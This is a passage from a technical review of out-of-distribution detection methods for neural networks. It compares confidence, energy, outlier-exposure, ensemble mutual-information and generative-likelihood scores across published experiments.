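Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Principled Detection of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, also used the largest probability as the score but changed how it is computed. Their method, ODIN, divides the logits by a large number, called the temperature, and shifts each image slightly in the direction that raises its top probability. At a temperature of 1,000, all the probabilities are close to 1/K, and the ranking depends almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit. That gap is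 2 for the logits (8, 8, 2) and 0.67 for (2, 1, 1), so the first input ranks higher, whereas at a temperature of 1 the second does.

In one CIFAR-10 test, ODIN cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. But Liang and colleagues chose the size of the input perturbation using 1,000 images from each OOD collection, and a developer who doesn't know which OOD inputs to expect has no such images. ODIN also failed on one CIFAR-100 network that assigned higher confidence to random noise than to photographs. At the 95% threshold, both the baseline and ODIN accepted all of the noise.

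The energy score needs no such tuning. Liu and colleagues report that it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR@95 across six OOD datasets from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number datasets. Most of the gain was therefore near one threshold, which may not be the one a developer wants.

### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

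Softmax probabilities sum to 1 over the known labels, so "none of these" is not a possible outcome. For this reason, Li and colleagues object that scores based on these probabilities measure uncertainty about the label rather than about the input's source. If they are right, a detector that uses such scores will flag ordinary inputs that are ambiguous and accept OOD inputs that look like one clear class.

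To test the first, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that human annotators judged to fit several labels. These images come from the same source as the rest of ImageNet, but the classifiers were much less certain about them. The OOD images came from *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), a collection of 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside the standard thousand, hand-picked from a larger version of ImageNet to differ in content but not in style. The AUROC for separating these from the multi-label images was only about 0.6. Energy could in principle do better, since strong support for two labels gives low energy, but it did not solve the problem.

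The multi-label images are a deliberately hard subset. When Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD with the ordinary ImageNet test images, the largest probability had an average AUROC of 0.80.

The second kind of failure is more common. Li and colleagues measured FPR@95 for 14 ImageNet models on ImageNet-OOD, nature photographs and close-ups of textures. On average, detectors using the largest probability accepted 66.5% of the OOD images. Detectors using the largest logit, entropy or energy each accepted more than 60%. Bigger models did better. On ImageNet-OOD, the rate was 83.2% for ResNet-18, a small network, and 56.2% for a very large one trained on images from across the internet.

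Using the largest logit instead of the largest probability helped on some data and hurt on others. With ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, it reduced the rate on textures from 66.2% to 54.4% but raised it on ImageNet-OOD from 77.4% to 80.4%.

No score could separate one class of textures, "striped", from ImageNet photographs. The AUROC was close to 0.5, and the models were as confident on striped textures as on the photographs. A plausible reason is that stripes are strong evidence for known labels such as zebra. Li and colleagues produced the same effect on a small scale by training a network to tell automobiles from trucks and then testing it on dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. Adversarial images can even have lower entropy than natural ones.

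Li and colleagues found similar failures in text. They took BART, a language model, in a version trained on Multi-NLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right 96.3% of the time on ordinary test pairs. They then gave it pairs from two other collections:

| OOD collection | Source of the text | OOD pairs accepted (FPR@95) |
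|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Image captions | 95–96% |
| QNLI | Questions and Wikipedia text | 83–88% |

A detector that ignored its input would accept 95%, so the scores were useless on SNLI. This matters if the purpose is to detect a change of source, which label uncertainty missed. It doesn't show that the model made confident mistakes, because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, and high confidence is appropriate when the model's answers are correct. QNLI is a clearer failure, because its task is to decide whether a passage answers a question, and the three labels don't fit that task.

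### Catching likely errors

The case for the largest probability is stronger when the aim is to catch mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 image classifiers under two definitions of success. In new-class detection, a score should separate ImageNet-OOD images from all ordinary ImageNet images. In failure detection, it should separate correctly classified images from both misclassified ordinary images and images of new classes.

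| Score | AUROC, new classes | AUROC, failures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Largest logit | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.831 |

None of the nine scores beat the largest probability by more than 0.01 on new classes, and none beat it at all on failures. Yang and colleagues examined the images separately and found that the largest logit ranked the new classes almost exactly as the largest probability did. The logit's small advantage came from scoring misclassified ordinary images as more normal, which counts as an improvement in new-class detection but makes errors harder to catch.

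They also found that the newer scores are more sensitive to changes in appearance. When they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still gave the right label with 98% confidence, higher than its confidence on 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Judged by energy, the photograph looked more ordinary than 99% of those images before the zoom but only 83.7% after it. Whether this is a fault depends on whether a detector should flag a familiar class with a new look, which is disputed, as the first section describes.

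*VOLTA* (2026) describes the same trade-off in earlier work, where many methods that detect OOD inputs better than the largest probability does are worse at identifying errors on ordinary inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a large benchmark, found that no method was best on every data set and that all performed poorly when the ordinary data included images with a changed appearance.

A developer could use two scores with separate thresholds, one for the input's source and one for its predicted label. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) paired the largest probability with each of many other scores, aiming to accept only ordinary inputs with correct labels. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of all ordinary inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. Compared with the largest probability alone,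 the best pair raised a CIFAR-100 classifier's F1 from 67.4 to 67.7 on near-OOD images and from 57.0 to 59.2 on far-OOD images. These figures use the thresholds that worked best on the test data, so a developer who had to set them beforehand would probably gain less.

Failing to separate a misclassified cat from an airplane, a class absent from training, does little harm when a score is used to catch errors, because neither predicted label should be trusted. It is a problem for someone who wants to collect examples of new classes. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) finds this overlap in classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, where misclassified in-distribution images with low confidence got the same range of scores as OOD images.

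### Training for high entropy on outliers

If a classifier is too confident about unfamiliar inputs, a developer can train it not to be. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second set of images, the outliers, to the training data. For each ordinary image x with label y and each outlier x′, training minimises

−log p(y|x) + λ H(u, p(·|x′))

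The first term is the usual classification loss. The second, weighted by λ, is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution u and the prediction p for the outlier. With K labels, this cross-entropy equals log K + KL(u||p), so it is smallest when the classifier gives every label the same probability. For three labels the minimum is 1.58 bits, while an outlier with the logits (8, 3, 2) has a cross-entropy of 5.30 bits.

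For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers from 80 million small web images, after removing any that appeared in CIFAR. The AUROC of the largest probability rose from 0.893 to 0.978. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it rose from 0.649 to 0.922 with outliers from a larger ImageNet collection. The test images came from different collections than the outliers, so the improvement extended beyond the collections used in training. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis. But the outliers had to be varied, because a classifier trained on images distorted with noise instead memorised the noise pattern and did no better on new OOD inputs.

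Liu and colleagues tested this training with the same CIFAR-10 network and OOD collections as before. The average FPR@95 of the largest probability fell from 51% to 8.5%. Their version, which trains the network to give outliers high energy and ordinary images low energy, reduced it to 3.3%. These gains are much larger than those from any change of formula.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that the effect on ordinary accuracy would be negligible. Li and colleagues found that outlier training lowered accuracy by more than 10% when familiar classes looked different. They trained two ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, one with outliers and one without, and tested them on images of the same classes from other collections and on CIFAR images with blur, snow and other corruptions. Outlier training also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, contrary to the earlier result. The training schedules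 may explain the difference, since Hendrycks and colleagues mostly added outliers in a short final stage, while Li and colleagues used them for all 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Detection improved on most of the new-class collections but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found a similar cost independently. Some leading detection methods lost about 15% in accuracy under even slight noise. They also prove a lower limit on the classification loss for familiar classes with a changed appearance:

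loss ≥ C − √(2 KL(u||p)) − 2d

Here the KL divergence is an average over inputs from new classes, C is a constant, and d measures how differently the available classifiers can behave on new classes and on changed versions of old ones. The square root is twice the bound on total variation in Pinsker's inequality. As training pushes predictions for new classes towards uniform, the KL term shrinks to zero and the lower bound on the loss rises. For example, an image of a cat in a snowstorm may share enough features with the outliers that the classifier becomes unsure about it too.

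The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, because C is unknown. If d is large, the limit may fall below zero and rule nothing out. Zhang and colleagues argue that d is often small in practice, since new classes vary so much that some will resemble familiar classes in bad conditions.

They consider the trade-off avoidable. Their alternative uses one kind of uncertainty to detect new classes and another for the label, so training on outliers no longer has to make the label prediction uniform. In their experiments, this method matched or beat the best detectors without losing accuracy on noisy images.

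## Mutual information between the label and the model's parameters

When a classifier gives two labels equal probability, the image may be ambiguous, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. The predictive entropy is 1 bit either way. One way to separate these cases is to train several classifiers on the same data and compare their predictions. If all of them give equal probabilities, the image is probably ambiguous, and more training data would not change that. If each is confident but they disagree, the training data did not determine how to label such an image.

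Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. Many researchers expect epistemic uncertainty to be the better sign of an OOD input. Its usual measure is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters.

### Splitting the predictive entropy

Let θ stand for the weights of a network and p_θ for the label distribution it predicts for some input. Many settings of the weights fit the training data. Bayesian statistics gives each setting a probability that depends on how well it fits and how plausible it was beforehand, and these probabilities form the posterior distribution. Averaging p_θ over the posterior gives a combined prediction p̄, whose entropy is

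H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(i) log p̄(i)

Since p̄ is the average of p_θ, that average can replace the first p̄(i):

H(p̄) = average over θ of [−Σ p_θ(i) log p̄(i)]

The expression in brackets is a cross-entropy, which equals an entropy plus a KL divergence. Therefore

H(p̄) = average of H(p_θ) + average of KL(p_θ||p̄)

The average of H(p_θ), often called the expected entropy, measures aleatoric uncertainty. The average divergence is the mutual information between the label and the weights, because it equals H(p̄), the entropy of the label when the weights are unknown, minus the expected entropy, which is the label's average entropy once the weights are known. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also how much we would expect to learn about the right weights from the true label.

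Nobody can average over every possible setting of a large network's weights, so developers use a sample. In an ensemble, they train several networks from different random starting points. Dropout, which takes less compute, switches off a random selection of a network's units. If a developer leaves it on after training, each run on the same image uses a slightly different network. A third method, the Laplace approximation, fits a bell curve around the trained weights and draws new weights from it. With any of these methods, developers estimate the mutual information by taking the entropy of the average prediction and subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions.

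The table shows three cases with the labels cat and dog, in bits.

| What the members predict (cat, dog) | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half say (0.99, 0.01), half say (0.01, 0.99) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All say (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Mutual information distinguishes the first row from the second, but entropy cannot. Both scores are low in the third row, where the predictions could come from an easy photograph of a cat or from an adversarial attack that has moved every member confidently to the same wrong label.

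Because the expected entropy is never negative, mutual information cannot exceed the predictive entropy. If the average prediction is (0.99, 0.01), the mutual information is at most 0.08 bits, no matter how the members differ. An attack that makes the combined model confident enough therefore lowers both scores.

### Interpolated digits and holes in the uncertainty

By 2018 several papers had used dropout to detect adversarial examples, but they computed different scores from it, such as the expected entropy or the variance of the predicted probabilities. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) asked which score suits the task and why. They hypothesized that adversarial images lie away from the set of natural images, in regions where the training data hardly constrain the model. They also showed that the variance is the leading term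 in an expansion of the mutual information, which may be why the variance had worked.

Their first experiment blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. The first mixed the pixels directly, which gives one digit faintly printed over another and looks like nothing in the training set. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers, called latent coordinates, and reconstructs the image from them. Mixing the latent coordinates of two digits gives a plausible handwritten shape between them. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information peaked for the pixel blends but stayed roughly constant along the latent blends. Halfway blends made from 3,000 random points of different classes showed the same contrast.

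Smith and Gal then used an autoencoder with only two latent coordinates to map the whole latent space. They decoded each point into an image and computed the dropout network's uncertainty about it. Close to the training data, the map looked as the theory predicts, with high entropy and low mutual information along the borders between digits. Further out, it had holes where the network classified nonsense images with high confidence, including a meaningless scribble that it classified as a 2.

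Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout sampling only near one good setting of the weights. Other settings that fit the data equally well might give different answers there. Combining a few dropout networks with different starting points removed some of the holes, but Smith and Gal note that such a group is not guaranteed to represent the true posterior.

### Cats against dogs

For a more realistic test, they took a ResNet trained on ImageNet and fitted a new final layer, with dropout, to tell cats from dogs. They ran each image through the network 20 times. The ordinary inputs were test photographs, some with random noise added. The adversarial inputs came from three attacks. In the results below, the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 5.

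| Attack | Label changed | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Iterative | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Iterative with momentum | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

An AUROC of 0.07 means that an adversarial image had higher entropy than an ordinary one in only 7% of pairs. The attacks lower the entropy by raising the probability of a wrong label, which leaves less probability for the other label. The network's predictions for many ordinary photographs were ambiguous, so it was usually more confident about the adversarial images than about the ordinary ones.

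Flagging low entropy instead of high would give an AUROC of 0.93 on the same images, higher than that of mutual information. But this detector would flag the clearest ordinary photographs first, and an attacker could evade it by stopping the attack as soon as the label changes.

Mutual information rose even though entropy, its upper limit, fell. To see how this is possible, suppose every run gives an ordinary photograph the class probabilities (0.7, 0.3). The entropy is 0.88 bits and the mutual information is zero. Suppose that for an adversarial image, half the runs give (1, 0) and half give (0.95, 0.05). The entropy falls to 0.17 bits, but the mutual information rises to 0.03 bits because the runs no longer agree. The attacks left small disagreements like this because they were designed only to change the label. An attacker who knew that mutual information was the detection score could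 also try to make the runs agree.

Mutual information was barely better than guessing at detecting the one-step attack, with an AUROC of 0.56. Smith and Gal suspect a connection with the attack's low success rate, but failed attacks in the test set do not explain the result, since leaving them out lowered the AUROC to 0.50. In their experiments, the iterative attack changed the label 90% of the time with dropout on and 76% with it off, yet they conclude that dropout makes a network harder to attack. Dropout also lowered this network's accuracy, which may account for part of the difference.

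### A ceiling set by the number of members

In an ensemble of M members, the mutual information measures how much a label drawn from a randomly chosen member's prediction reveals about which member was chosen. Identifying one of M equally likely members takes log₂ M bits, so the mutual information cannot exceed that amount. The limit is 1 bit for two members and 2.32 bits for five.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) derive this upper bound differently in *Position*. For any label, the average of M probabilities lies between the largest of them and the largest divided by M. The label's surprisal under the whole ensemble is therefore at most log M higher than under the member that gives it the highest probability. They conclude that an ensemble can express only a limited amount of ignorance, so mild and severe shifts may get similar scores.

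It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because an input reaches the ceiling only if every member puts all its probability on a different label, which is probably rare with five members and ten labels. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) sets out a family of nine measures, including one without a ceiling that averages the KL divergence between pairs of members instead of comparing each member with the average. When half the members assign probabilities (0.99, 0.01) and half assign (0.01, 0.99), this measure is 3.2 bits, while mutual information is 0.92. It is still zero when all members make the same mistake. Aldomà and colleagues list this as a separate failure, and it looks more serious than the ceiling.

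Aldomà and colleagues tested five small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The test set was 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% house numbers from SVHN. House numbers were concentrated among the inputs with high predictive entropy, but many CIFAR-10 photographs also had high predictive entropy. The mutual information of the house numbers was not systematically higher than that of the photographs. Mutual information mostly rose and fell with the expected entropy, and when they put more house numbers in the test set, the average mutual information at a given expected entropy went down.

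They also ranked the images by each score, removed the most suspicious ones first and measured accuracy on the rest. Mutual information did worst, behind both the expected entropy and the largest probability. But this test mixes OOD detection with error detection, because removing either a house number or a misclassified photograph raises the accuracy. The networks got only about 68% of CIFAR-10 right, so a score that tracks ordinary errors has an advantage.

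### Less disagreement with more data

Mutual information measures what remains to be learned about the parameters, so it tends to shrink as the training set grows. For example, if every possible bias of a coin is equally plausible at first, the next toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and its mutual information with the bias is 0.28 bits. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the entropy is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0.007 bits.

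Li and colleagues see a basic problem with using epistemic uncertainty as an OOD score: with unlimited ID data, the posterior collapses to a single model, so disagreement between models disappears even though OOD inputs still exist. To illustrate this, they took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted one linear layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation for the posterior over that layer's weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

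This experiment scored inputs by the largest probability in the averaged prediction, so it demonstrates the collapse but doesn't measure mutual information. A linear layer on fixed features is also an easy case for the argument, because enough data will determine all of its weights. Data constrain a deep network far less, so two networks can make the same predictions for every cat and dog but different ones for an airplane, and more photographs of cats and dogs may not remove that difference. Experiments on large networks would be needed to find out how fast such differences shrink as data is added.

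### Comparing measures of disagreement

Mutual information is one of several ways to score disagreement among the members of an ensemble. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive a family of such measures by changing the loss function. Each measure is the expected reduction in loss when a forecaster who uses the average prediction learns the true label distribution. With the logarithmic loss, this is mutual information. With the Brier loss, it is the average squared difference between the members' probabilities and the mean. With the zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top label is right, it is how much more probability members give, on average, to their own top label than to the group's.

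They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each score separated its test images from three other collections. These are the AUROCs for an ensemble of five:

| OOD images | Logarithmic (mutual information) | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

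Mutual information also scored highest with dropout, at 0.829 to 0.837, and with the Laplace approximation, at 0.845 to 0.865. Its lead over the Brier measure is small. The zero-one measure does worse because it ignores any disagreement that leaves the top label unchanged. If half the members predict probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) and half predict (0.6, 0.4), the zero-one measure is zero, while the mutual information is 0.21 bits.

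*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), an earlier version of the work by the same group, reports gaps that were sometimes much wider for a classifier of ImageNet photographs. With dropout, mutual information separated house numbers from ImageNet with an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.580 for the Brier measure. On ImageNet-O, a harder collection of unfamiliar objects, the AUROC for mutual information fell to 0.711. Hofman and colleagues caution that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift.

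A single number for disagreement doesn't show which labels are in dispute. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide it among the labels. If the members give label k an average probability μ(k), with variance v(k) across members, the label's share is

C(k) = v(k) / (2μ(k))

and the shares add up to roughly the mutual information in nats. Dividing by μ(k) stops rare labels from disappearing. A label with an average probability of 0.01 has a variance below 0.01 however much the members disagree about it.

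The approximation is good when the members' predictions differ slightly and worse when they differ a lot. If half the members predict (0.99, 0.01) and the other half predict (0.01, 0.99), the shares add up to 0.69 bits, a quarter less than the true 0.92. Toure and Stephens provide a warning indicator based on the skewness of the probabilities, but it is zero here because the disagreement is symmetrical.

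The OOD detection experiments used two tasks. In one, networks trained on pictures of clothing received pictures of Japanese characters. In the other, networks that predict deaths in intensive care received the records of newborns.

| Score | Clothing against characters | Intensive care against newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the shares | 0.735 | 0.815 |
| Mutual information | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Sum of the variances | 0.710 | 0.778 |
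| Largest probability | 0.665 | 0.688 |

The sum of the shares outperformed mutual information by about as much as the results varied between training runs. With an ensemble on the newborn task, the two scored 0.753 and 0.752. The separate shares are more informative. The survival label's share was 2.15 times as high for newborns as for patients in the original data, while the death label's share was only 1.30 times as high. A detector that used only the death label's share would have reached an AUROC of 0.740.

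When some errors are worse than others, each class's share of the mutual information can be more useful than the total. Toure and Stephens trained a network to grade eye disease from photographs of the retina and had it defer the 20% of cases that looked most doubtful. When they chose those cases by mutual information, the network graded 33.9% of the remaining serious cases as safe. Choosing by the larger of the two serious grades' shares reduced this to 30.2%.

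### Disagreement against plain ambiguity

None of this shows that disagreement is a better OOD score than the expected entropy or the predictive entropy. Hofman and colleagues compared measures of epistemic uncertainty only with one another. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) made a wider comparison in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, training ImageNet classifiers with 18 methods of estimating uncertainty. Where a method produced a range of predictions, they computed up to 14 scores from it. The OOD inputs were ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions strong enough to cut accuracy by 27%.

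Mucsányi and colleagues found that the best score for a method was often not one that measures disagreement. Among the methods that produce a range of predictions, a shallow ensemble (a single network with several output layers) performed best, but its lead over an ordinary classifier disappeared when they scored it by mutual information instead of by its best score.

Aldomà and colleagues interpret these results as showing that aleatoric scores detect OOD inputs better than epistemic scores do. They report the same pattern in the experiments of Schweighofer and colleagues and in *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024), which also derives uncertainty measures from loss functions. Schweighofer and colleagues list the limitations of epistemic measures on OOD data among their main findings.

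| Work | Scores compared | Unusual inputs | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Gal | Mutual information, predictive entropy | Adversarial cats and dogs | Mutual information |
| Hofman and colleagues | Three measures of disagreement | Images from other collections | Mutual information |
| Toure and Stephens | Three measures of disagreement, largest probability | Characters, newborns | Disagreement |
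| Mucsányi and colleagues | Up to fourteen scores per method | Corrupted photographs | Often not disagreement |
| Aldomà and colleagues | Expected entropy, mutual information, largest probability | House numbers | Expected entropy and largest probability |

These results are compatible because mutual information can be the best measure of disagreement and still perform worse than a measure of ambiguity on some data. The type of shift probably matters too. Blur removes detail that every member relies on, so all their predictions become less certain and the expected entropy rises. For newborns, the evidence suggests that disagreement works better. With only two labels in that task, predictive entropy ranks inputs exactly as the largest probability does, so it would presumably also have scored about 0.69, compared with 0.80 for mutual information.

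Smith and Gal treat the entropy of the averaged prediction as a mixture of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues classify the same quantity as aleatoric whenever the averaged model makes the predictions. Two papers that report better results for "aleatoric" scores may therefore be using different formulas.

The two parts, expected entropy and mutual information, may also not measure different things. In the ImageNet experiments of Mucsányi and colleagues, the two ranked images almost alike, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method they could test. They estimated that the data make a correlation of no more than 0.45 unavoidable. When they paired an ordinary classifier's output with a score from the network's internal features, the correlation fell to 0.15, so scores from different parts of a network can be much more distinct.

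Toure and Stephens attribute the problem to how the networks were trained. They replaced some training labels with random ones, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty without changing epistemic uncertainty. In networks that learned a posterior for all their weights, mutual information changed by less than 0.5% when expected entropy rose by 10%. In networks with frozen, pre-trained features and a Bayesian final layer, it changed by 7% to 18%. Smith and Gal's cat and dog network also had frozen features.

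Training cannot be the whole explanation. Aldomà and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and swapped up to half of the cat and dog labels. The average expected entropy rose and the average mutual information stayed about the same, as theory predicts. Yet images that were high in one still tended to be high in the other. The two parts can respond differently to a change in the training data and still rank individual images in much the same order, which is what a detector depends on. A developer who has an ensemble can compute all of these scores from the same predictions with almost no extra computation, so it makes sense to compare them on the kinds of shift the system is likely to encounter.

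### Adding a model of the input

Aldomà and colleagues draw a more general conclusion. Entropy and mutual information both describe the label given the input, p(y|x), and take for granted that the input belongs in the classifier at all. They propose modelling the probability of the input as well and multiplying the two:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

A good p(x) would make the product low even for an airplane that every member classifies as a dog. In the test with house numbers, removing the images with the lowest product gave much better accuracy on the rest than removing images by any of the other scores. However, the test used the true p(x), which no deployed system has, so the result shows how much a perfect input model could add.

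They acknowledge two difficulties. Accurate density models of images are very hard to build, and a low product can come from either an unusual input or an uncertain label. Keeping the two factors separate would avoid the second problem, for instance by using p(x) to screen inputs before they reach the classifier. Li and colleagues would object even to a perfect p(x), because the likelihood ratio also depends on how probable the input is under the OOD distribution.

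## Likelihood under a model of the inputs

Aldomà and colleagues used the true p(x), but a developer has to estimate it by training a density model on ordinary inputs. The obvious rule is to flag inputs to which the model assigns a low density, or likelihood. Christopher Bishop proposed this rule for neural networks in 1994. On images, however, modern models often gave higher likelihoods to the inputs that should have been flagged than to ordinary ones.

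### How a model assigns a density

An autoregressive model predicts the values in an image one at a time, each from the values before it. The log-likelihood of the image is the sum of the log-probabilities of its values:

log p(x) = Σ log p(x(i) | x(1), …, x(i−1))

PixelCNN is a well-known model of this kind, and language models use the same formula for tokens.

A normalizing flow learns an invertible function f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training adjusts f until the lists look like draws from N(0, I), in which each number independently follows the standard bell curve. To generate an image, the model draws a random z and runs f backwards. The log-likelihood is

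log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term, called the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. For example, if x is a single number and f(x) = 2x, then f maps a short interval around x to an interval twice as wide around 2x, so the density at x is twice the height of the bell curve at 2x.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in small steps, and it generates an image by applying these steps to pure noise. The steps can be rewritten as a continuous flow, so a similar formula gives the likelihood.

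Researchers often report surprisal in bits per dimension, which is the total surprisal divided by the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels. A model that assigns equal probability to every level gives a surprisal of 8 bits per dimension.

### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on house numbers from SVHN. They also trained a flow model on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and tested it on MNIST digits. In both cases, the model assigned lower surprisal to the unfamiliar images than to images from the dataset it was trained on.

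| Training data | Surprisal of ordinary test images | Surprisal of OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 bits per dimension | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 bits per dimension | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The gap between photographs and house numbers is about 3,300 bits per image. The entire distribution of scores shifted, so a few outliers do not explain the gap. In a later test of a flow on the same pair of datasets, the rule that flags low likelihood had an AUROC of 0.063 (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024, *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*).

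Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with PixelCNN and with variational autoencoders, which compute only a lower bound on the likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five flows did not help, and stopping the training early would not have helped either. The reversal occurred in only one direction, since a flow trained on house numbers gave photographs a lower likelihood, as it should. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 flow.

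Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers, even though the model assigns house numbers such high likelihood.

The 2018 paper offers a partial explanation. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the photographs' distribution, where the density is higher. For flows with a constant volume term, an approximate calculation predicts the reversal whatever the model's weights. It also predicts that moving pixel values towards middle grey raises an image's likelihood, which happened with both collections.

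### Entropy against divergence

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general account. Suppose inputs come from a distribution q and a model assigns them the density p. Since log p(x) equals log q(x) minus log(q(x)/p(x)), averaging over q gives

average of log p(x) = −H(q) − KL(q||p)

If the model is perfect, ordinary inputs come from p, so the divergence is zero and their average log-likelihood is −H(p). OOD inputs therefore get a higher average log-likelihood whenever H(q) + KL(q||p) is less than H(p), which can happen when q has low enough entropy, even though it diverges from p.

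For an example the size of a CIFAR-10 image, let ordinary inputs be lists of 3,072 numbers drawn from N(0, I), and let OOD inputs come from N(0, 0.25 I), which has half the standard deviation. In nats per dimension:

| | Inputs from p | Inputs from q |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the source | 1.419 | 0.726 |
| KL divergence from p | 0 | 0.318 |
| Average surprisal under p | 1.419 | 1.044 |

The entropy falls by 0.693 and the divergence adds back only 0.318, so the average log-likelihood of the OOD inputs is higher by 0.375 nats per dimension, or 1,152 nats in all. The log-likelihoods of individual inputs vary far less than that, with a standard deviation of 39 nats for ordinary inputs and 10 for OOD ones. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to get from a gap between averages to a bound on individual inputs. In this example, the bound implies that the OOD input has the higher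 likelihood in at least 99.8% of pairs. The low-likelihood rule therefore ranks almost every pair wrongly, even though the density is exact and the two sources are easy to tell apart.

Swapping the sources makes the model N(0, 0.25 I). OOD inputs then average 2.226 nats of surprisal per dimension, against 0.726 for ordinary inputs, so the rule works. On images, too, the rule fails in only one direction.

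Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropy and divergence terms on real images, because entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The Glow results allow a rough estimate if each dataset's surprisal under a flow trained on that dataset stands in for its entropy. This surprisal is 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.057 for SVHN, a drop of 1.407. SVHN images have a surprisal of 2.389 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 flow, so the divergence is about 0.332, roughly a quarter of the drop in entropy.

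The perfect-model case is difficult to apply to photographs. If no CIFAR-10 photograph could also be a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the cause. But the error can be too small to notice in training. Suppose a model is perfect except that it assigns a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to house numbers. It will never generate one in practice, and its training loss barely changes. The surprisal of a house number is then only 230 nats above its value under a perfect model of house numbers. The estimated entropy gap between the two collections is about 3,000 nats, so house numbers would still typically have lower surprisal than CIFAR-10 photographs.

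### The typical set

In the example, the most likely input is the list of 3,072 zeros. Its log-likelihood is 1,536 nats above the average for ordinary inputs, but p will almost never produce anything like it. The length of a list is its distance from zero, and for draws from p it is nearly always close to √3,072 ≈ 55.4. Draws from q have a length of about 27.7, and the chance that p produces one that short is below 10⁻⁴²⁴. There are so many more lists with lengths near 55 than near zero that their number more than makes up for the lower density of each.

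The inputs that p does produce form its typical set, whose members have a surprisal close to the entropy:

|−log p(x) − H(p)| ≤ ε

Nalisnick and colleagues turned this definition into a test that flags a batch of M inputs if its average surprisal is unusually high or low. The test compares that average with the model's entropy, which they estimate by the average surprisal of the training images. To choose ε, they draw many random batches of M held-out ordinary images and take the deviation that 99% of those batches stay within. With Glow, the test flagged at most 2% of ordinary batches and the following shares of OOD batches.

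| Training data | OOD images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
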